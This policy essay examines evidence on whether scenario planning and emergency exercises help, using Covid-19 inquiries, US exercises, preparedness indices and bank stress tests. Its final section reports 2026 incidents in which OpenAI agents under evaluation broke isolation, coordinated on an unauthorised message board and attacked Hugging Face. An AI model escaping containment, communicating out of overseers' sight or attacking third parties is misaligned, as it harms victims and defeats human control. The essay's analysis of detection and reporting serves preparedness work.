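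Scoblic argues that the Coast Guard's scenario exercises helped it think about the long term while it dealt with daily emergencies. However, the Coast Guard also received new duties and more money after the attacks of September 2001, which would have changed how it prepared even without scenarios. A researcher could better test whether the exercises helped by finding dated records of officers changing a plan because of a scenario, then checking whether the change later proved useful.

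### How little of the research measures results

Reviews of the field suggest that few researchers have measured the outcomes of scenario planning. Phadnis and colleagues had found only three experiments by 2014, though companies had used the method for more than 40 years. They also note that two broad reviews, from 2005 and 2010, mentioned no empirical assessments.

Later reviews describe a similar gap. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* observes that previous reviews mainly grouped the techniques for developing scenarios, and it proposes a framework linking planning processes to outcomes so that researchers can test the links. Frith and Tapinos (2020) write that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but they rarely find good evidence of how each recommended step leads to a particular result.

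An experiment that compares scenario planning with no planning cannot show which part of the exercise helped. Officials might benefit from reading about several futures, from talking to other departments or from setting aside a day to think. If most of the benefit comes from talking to other departments, a ministry could get it from an ordinary meeting and save the cost of writing 30-page scenarios.

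*Scenario Planning in Organization* (2025), a review of 26 articles, still focuses on scenario planning's objectives, methods and applications. A ministry can learn from such work how organisations use scenarios, but not whether those organisations did better than similar ones that did not use them.

The EEA's *Looking back on looking forward* reviewed evaluations of scenarios in environmental policy and found too little research on their influence. It concludes that even well-made scenarios can fail if they contain irrelevant information, lack support from the people who matter or have no proper place in the organisation that should use them. An exercise may therefore fail because the people who control budgets did not take part, even if its scenarios were good. But supporters can use this explanation to excuse any failure unless they say beforehand what support the exercise needs.

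Parker gives practical reasons for the lack of experiments. Few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and the decisions are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Researchers therefore often use students, who may react differently from a minister who has 20 years' experience and faces an election.

### Testing scenarios about AI

Experiments with students, fisheries and ports are only indirect evidence about AI. Officials start with far stronger opinions about AI than about a port's rail lines, and they hear new claims about AI every week. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which Tetlock (2025) co-wrote, studies how people change their minds when they debate AI risk. Unlike debaters, people who read a scenario get only the author's side, with no opponent to challenge weak arguments.

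RAND researchers and Metaculus have developed a method that combines scenarios with forecasts. It brings together subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. Scoblic and Tetlock's essay *A Better Crystal Ball* explains why scenarios and forecasts might work well together. They write that scenarios often provide "too panoramic a view of the future to be useful", while forecasts provide too narrow a view (quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction*, 2020). *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* demonstrates the new method on the question of how AI will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products, but does not show that officials who use the method make better decisions.

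A government could test that directly by randomly giving officials scenarios, forecasts or both, then asking each official to divide an imaginary budget between waiting, broad preparation and an emergency programme. Researchers would decide beforehand how well each choice performs across a wide range of futures, including some in which preparation wastes money. They would also ask the officials for AI forecasts that could be scored within a year, and repeat all the questions three months later.

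Such a test would need more people than a typical workshop has. If 30% of officials choose a robust plan after reading forecasts, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. A test with three groups would need about 480 people. A large government could find that many officials, but it has too few ministers to run the test on ministers alone.

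Testing whether scenarios improve a government's results would take longer. The Government Office for Science could give its next set of scenarios, with a workshop, to a randomly chosen half of departments a year before the rest. Outside reviewers could then judge all the departments' plans without knowing which departments received the scenarios early. Britain has only about two dozen ministerial departments, so the comparison would detect only a large effect. It would still provide better evidence than asking participants whether they enjoyed the workshop.

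## Did planning help when emergencies came?

Covid-19 tested more emergency plans than any other recent event. Many governments had written and rehearsed pandemic plans, and some have since published what they did with the results of those rehearsals. These records are better evidence of whether planning helps than questionnaires filled in after a workshop, although we cannot compare how the same country would have fared with and without a plan.

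### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and covered influenza. Officials believed it would also work for other respiratory diseases ("ready for flu, ready for anything"). The strategy called for flexible planning across a wide range of scenarios. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) finds that this flexibility was missing in practice, and that the government virtually abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

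The strategy assumed that healthy people would carry on with normal life and follow advice voluntarily. It prepared the country to look after the sick and bury the dead, but not to stop the virus spreading. Nobody had worked out in advance when a lockdown might be justified or what harm it would do.

A separate programme covered rare, very dangerous diseases such as Ebola. It did include testing, contact tracing and isolation, but only for small numbers of patients, with eight specialist beds in England for airborne diseases. Officials had therefore planned for a small outbreak they could contain and a large one they could not, but not for a large outbreak that a country could contain, which is roughly how South Korea and Taiwan treated Covid-19.

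The Inquiry recommends planning for a range of diseases, with fatality rates from 0.01% to more than 10%, and listing the possible responses to each and their side effects. A later report from the Inquiry, excerpted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), says that decision-makers will react faster if they have considered more scenarios beforehand. That is a reasonable lesson from one failure, but nobody has measured the effect. A country could also write many scenarios without building what it would need to respond to them.

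### The lessons Britain did not finish

Britain had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016, participants in Exercise Alice worked through a scenario in which three patients brought Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) to England and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. They asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people.

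They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It partly completed some of them, but not the briefing paper or the work on quarantine. In September 2020 the department accepted that it might have started building testing systems earlier if it had better understood how Asian countries responded.

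Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

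A committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza four months later, but nobody mentioned that conclusion. The board that the government set up to work through the lessons did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

This was partly because officials had moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. But the board had already fallen behind, and the Inquiry thinks it would have missed its deadline anyway. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, said he had found the board's existence reassuring. An exercise can therefore leave a country worse off if ministers see that a committee exists and assume it is fixing the problem.

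The Inquiry concludes that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. That is probably right about social care and hospital capacity, which Cygnus covered. But Cygnus began in the seventh week of its imagined pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. No British exercise had tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Acting on all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have filled those gaps, though Alice's shorter list addressed some of them.

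The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (July 2024) said that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The Inquiry asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a report published within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six months.

The UK government held Exercise Pegasus on three days in September and October 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), the exercise used an invented enterovirus and covered the disease's emergence and containment, stages that Cygnus had skipped. The government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which has since replaced the 2011 strategy, draws only on early findings from Pegasus because the full report is due in winter 2026, about a year after the main exercise days. A recovery phase planned for 2026 may explain the delay, but departments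 have had to start work without the full list of what went wrong.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a pandemic exercise called Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019, only months before the COVID-19 pandemic. In the exercise, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals responded to a simulated outbreak of a new strain of bird flu.

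HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes many of the problems that followed. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. A pandemic did not count as a major disaster under the main disaster law, so the federal disaster fund would probably not pay for the response. HHS would need more than $10 billion at once for vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and other countries would compete for the same imports.

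The confusion about leadership returned within months. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, later found that coordination had been harder because existing plans did not give it a lead role in a pandemic. A plan that FEMA and HHS finished in March 2020 still put HHS in charge.

Crimson Contagion shows that an exercise can identify the right gaps, but it provides little evidence about whether closing them would have helped. HHS dated its report January 2020. HuffPost, relaying the New York Times, reported that the administration did little about many of the lessons. The government could not have built a mask industry between August and January, but Congress might have changed the funding rules in that time, and officials could certainly have decided who was in charge.

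### South Korea's exercise in December 2019

On 17 December 2019, two weeks before Wuhan announced its outbreak, about two dozen South Korean specialists discussed how to respond if a family returned from China with an unidentified pneumonia. The Taipei Times (2020) reports that one of the experts involved said the exercise led directly to tools the country used less than a month later. The Japan Times (2022) calls the timing a fluke but links the choice of subject to the 2015 MERS outbreak, which had led South Korea to overhaul how it responds to disease.

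In *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, Kim, Kang and colleagues give enough detail to judge how much the exercise itself contributed. The agency had set up a laboratory task force in 2018. Before the exercise, the task force already had a procedure for unexplained respiratory disease, which involved testing a patient for 31 known pathogens to rule them out. The exercise showed that the procedure also needed a test that would react to any coronavirus, including one nobody had seen before.

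The task force added such a test in early January. On 19 January, the test was positive for a traveller from Wuhan at Incheon airport. Sequencing then matched the virus to the genome China had released a week earlier, and South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January.

The exercise may have saved some time, but probably only days. In 2008, scientists had published a method for detecting all known coronaviruses. By early January, reports from China pointed to a new coronavirus, which gave the laboratory another reason to add the test. The World Health Organization's website carried a test specific to the new virus from 13 January.

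South Korea's bigger advantage was the number of laboratories it could use. All 18 of its regional public health institutes were running the general coronavirus test by 24 January. By 9 March, 118 institutions could carry out about 20,000 tests a day for the new virus. An afternoon's discussion in December could not have created those laboratories. Kim and colleagues worked for the agency they were describing, but their timeline supports giving the discussion less credit.

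Alice is hard to compare with the Korean exercise, although both involved a coronavirus, because South Korea had also been through a serious outbreak. That outbreak probably did more than any exercise to persuade politicians to pay for laboratories and isolation rooms. Taiwan had a similar experience in 2003 with SARS, another coronavirus disease, while Britain had only one confirmed SARS case.

### Whether better-prepared countries had fewer deaths

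Comparing many countries might avoid the problem of relying on two or three stories. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It ranked the United States first and Britain second.

Early studies suggested that higher preparedness scores did not predict fewer deaths, and might even predict more. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index with deaths per million people up to July 2020 and found a correlation of 0.31. This suggests that the index accounted for only about 10% of the variation in deaths, and that higher-scoring countries tended to report slightly more of them. A second preparedness score did no better. The two scores agreed closely with each other, but that does not show that either measured preparedness correctly.

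Reported deaths are a poor measure for this purpose. Suppose that in every country the virus kills 5% of infected people over 70 and 0.1% of other infected people.

| | Country A (high score) | Country B (low score) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 70 | 20% | 5% |
| Deaths per 100,000 infected | 1,000 + 80 = 1,080 | 250 + 95 = 345 |
| Share of deaths recorded | All | A third |
| Reported deaths | 1,080 | 115 |

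Country A appears to have done nine times worse, although an infected person of any given age faces the same risk in both countries. Rich countries tend to have higher scores, older populations and better records, so differences in age and record-keeping both distorted the real comparison.

*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* examined deaths in the first 300 days, adjusting first for unreported deaths and then for age. A ratio above 1 means that higher preparedness scores went with higher death rates. The ratio was 1.03 using reported deaths, 0.93 after adjusting for unreported deaths, and 0.90 after also adjusting for age. Most of the change came from counting deaths that official figures had missed.

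Whether preparedness appears to have helped also depends on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared countries' index scores with their death rates in major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. One possible reason is that the first wave hit well-connected western countries hardest, before their laboratories and vaccination programmes could make much difference.

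Some parts of the index may also matter more than others. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* argues that the virus directly caused most of the uncounted deaths in the first wave. In its analysis of those deaths, the score for detecting outbreaks consistently stood out from the rest of the index.

The corrected results are encouraging, but they do not show that planning saved lives, because countries with high scores usually also have more money, more doctors and a more capable civil service. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2026 study of 59 countries, has a further problem. It treats preparedness as a pre-pandemic condition but measures it with the index's 2021 edition. By then, governments had spent more than a year building laboratories because of Covid-19.

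### Hurricane Pam, and exercises that banks cannot ignore

People had died before because lessons were not fully acted on. In July 2004, FEMA gathered officials in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam, that sent water over the levees around New Orleans. In the scenario, more than a million people evacuated, and planners estimated that over 60,000 would die.

Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Most residents got out beforehand, but this was not due to the Pam exercise alone, because Louisiana had also improved its evacuation routes after a real hurricane in September 2004. Officials had not finished planning transport for people without cars, and tens of thousands of people ended up in a stadium and a convention centre without adequate supplies. A Senate investigation found that FEMA had put off follow-up meetings partly because it could not find a small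 sum for travel.

Banking regulators have a way of making such delays harder. In an American stress test, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and calculates how much capital each large bank would lose. Since 2020 the result has fed directly into how much capital the bank must hold. Leaving out an extra charge for the very largest banks, the rule is:

- Required capital ratio = 4.5% + the fall in the ratio during the test + a year's planned dividends, with the last two together counting as at least 2.5%

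A bank whose ratio falls by four percentage points in the test, and which plans dividends worth half a point, must therefore hold 4.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 9%. If it drops below that, limits on dividends and bonuses apply automatically, without anyone having to remember the exercise or find money to act on its lessons.

Large American banks survived the 2020 recession without a rescue, but governments were also spending trillions to support households and firms, so it is hard to tell how much stress tests helped. Stress tests can also focus on the wrong danger. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had not yet had its first stress test, and one might not have revealed the weakness, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios at the time had low or falling interest rates.

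An AI regulator could still use the method. It might time how long a company takes to find and stop a runaway agent, and forbid the company from running its most capable agents unattended until it can do this within a set time. The regulator would have to vary the test, or companies would prepare only for the version they expected.

### What studies of exercises measure

The United States has spent well over $20 billion since 2002 on preparing for health emergencies, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. The paper found many anecdotes about better responses, but little systematic data for comparing programmes. Large emergencies are too rare for researchers to collect many results.

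Most research on exercises therefore evaluates only the exercise itself. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a 2025 review, includes 15 articles. Ten describe and evaluate a single exercise, three cover several exercises, and two are about evaluation methods. The review has no category for studies that followed participants into a real emergency.

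One of the better evaluations studied an online exercise about emergencies involving children. Researchers surveyed participants before the exercise, after it, and again one and six months later, and independent observers watched the exercise. The surveys can show whether people still feel prepared after six months, but a nurse who feels prepared may still not know which door the ambulances will use. The observers could only judge how participants handled invented patients.

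Evaluators do not know which ways of assessing a disaster exercise work best, according to *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023).

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response* studied the response to a real terrorist attack with many casualties. It distinguishes two benefits of exercises. Staff can learn their roles by practising them, and organisations can discover gaps in plans, training and resources. Staff may benefit from the practice even if nobody reads the exercise report, but discovering gaps helps only if somebody closes them. Hundreds of participants could have reported confidence in a survey after Cygnus even though most of the exercise's lessons had still not been fully implemented in 2020.

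### When earlier work paid off

Some British preparations did help in 2020, including those for a no-deal Brexit. Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for that emergency, had taken staff away from pandemic planning, but the government had also recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. Two ministers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this work had helped the country respond. They had been responsible for some of it, though, and nobody has compared its benefits with the harm done by interrupting pandemic planning.

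The board set up after Cygnus had also finished a draft pandemic bill, which gave officials a starting point for the emergency law that Parliament passed in March 2020. A draft law takes very little effort to keep ready, and it can be useful even if the disease is not the one planners expected.

The cases suggest four things that a plan needs before the emergency begins.

| Needed in advance | Where it existed | Where it was missing |
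|---|---|---|
| People and money to act on lessons | South Korea's laboratory task force | Exercise Alice's 12 actions |
| Legal powers | Britain's draft pandemic bill | HHS's authority over other departments |
| Stocks, and a way to deliver them | Medicines bought for Operation Yellowhammer | British protective equipment, which was slow to leave the stores |
| Plans for more than one version of the event | South Korea's general coronavirus test | Britain's influenza strategy |

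Protective equipment shows why the third row has two parts. The health department's top official said Britain never ran out of it nationally, but he accepted that some places had shortages.

This pattern comes from a few cases that people studied because of how they ended. Investigators of a failure will nearly always find recommendations that were not carried out, but they rarely check whether the successful countries had left some undone too. A fairer test would take every major exercise from 2010 to 2019, record which lessons each government had acted on by January 2020, and only then look at how each country fared.

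Several senior British officials have concluded that the government relied too much on plans and should build flexible capabilities instead. Mengesha and colleagues draw a similar lesson for AI, noting that British preparations had not accounted for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. The argument is persuasive for laboratories and trained staff, which can deal with many diseases. But it can also become an excuse for leaving hard questions open, such as when to order a lockdown, which ministers would still have had to decide in March 2020 even with more laboratories.

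### The AI incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face was a small, partial test of how well companies handle an AI that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

People had foreseen much of this. OpenAI had treated its models' hacking ability as a serious danger since February, and players in RAND's crisis games in 2025 had asked for a quick way to trace an AI agent to its owner. As with Britain's influenza plan, people knew the general danger but got an important assumption wrong. The evaluation was supposed to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but METR's investigation found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised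 message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had published rules about safeguards for dangerous models, but it took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. If the agents had been copying themselves to other computers, even a good containment plan would have started nine days after the attack began. No government plan appears to have helped to find them. The companies investigated quickly once they knew. OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on 26 August, just over five weeks after OpenAI's discovery. By contrast, local councils in Britain received the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court.

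Another question is how soon a company should tell others what it knows. OpenAI learned in August of a breach of the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reported it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. The ministry's contingency plan gives its testing team access to a model within two days of a company's report. In a case like this, those two days would not have started until 10 September.

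A company may have good reasons to check the facts before reporting a problem, since a mistaken report could make a hospital or an agency shut down a working system. Governments can allow time for this by requiring a short first notice within a day or two and a full report later.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about planning than the pandemic. Covid-19 tested nearly every government at once, over several years, and researchers could compare results by counting deaths. The AI incidents involved one developer and a few victims, and much of the evidence came from that developer. They mainly tested whether companies could notice and report a problem, and hardly tested governments. OpenAI could stop the agents once it had identified them, which might not be possible with a model running on rented computers.

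The mildness of the AI incidents is a risk because it could encourage complacency. Britain came through the 2009 swine flu pandemic without needing many of its stockpiles, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks this gave its governments a false sense of security. The AI companies, at least, seem to have taken the incidents seriously, since they paused training afterwards.

AI incidents happen far more often than pandemics, so a ministry could treat each one as a drill. For the Hugging Face attack, it could ask its duty officer when the ministry would have heard about it, whom the officer would have called, and which legal power would have let somebody disconnect the agents. If the officer cannot answer, the ministry knows what to fix before the next incident.
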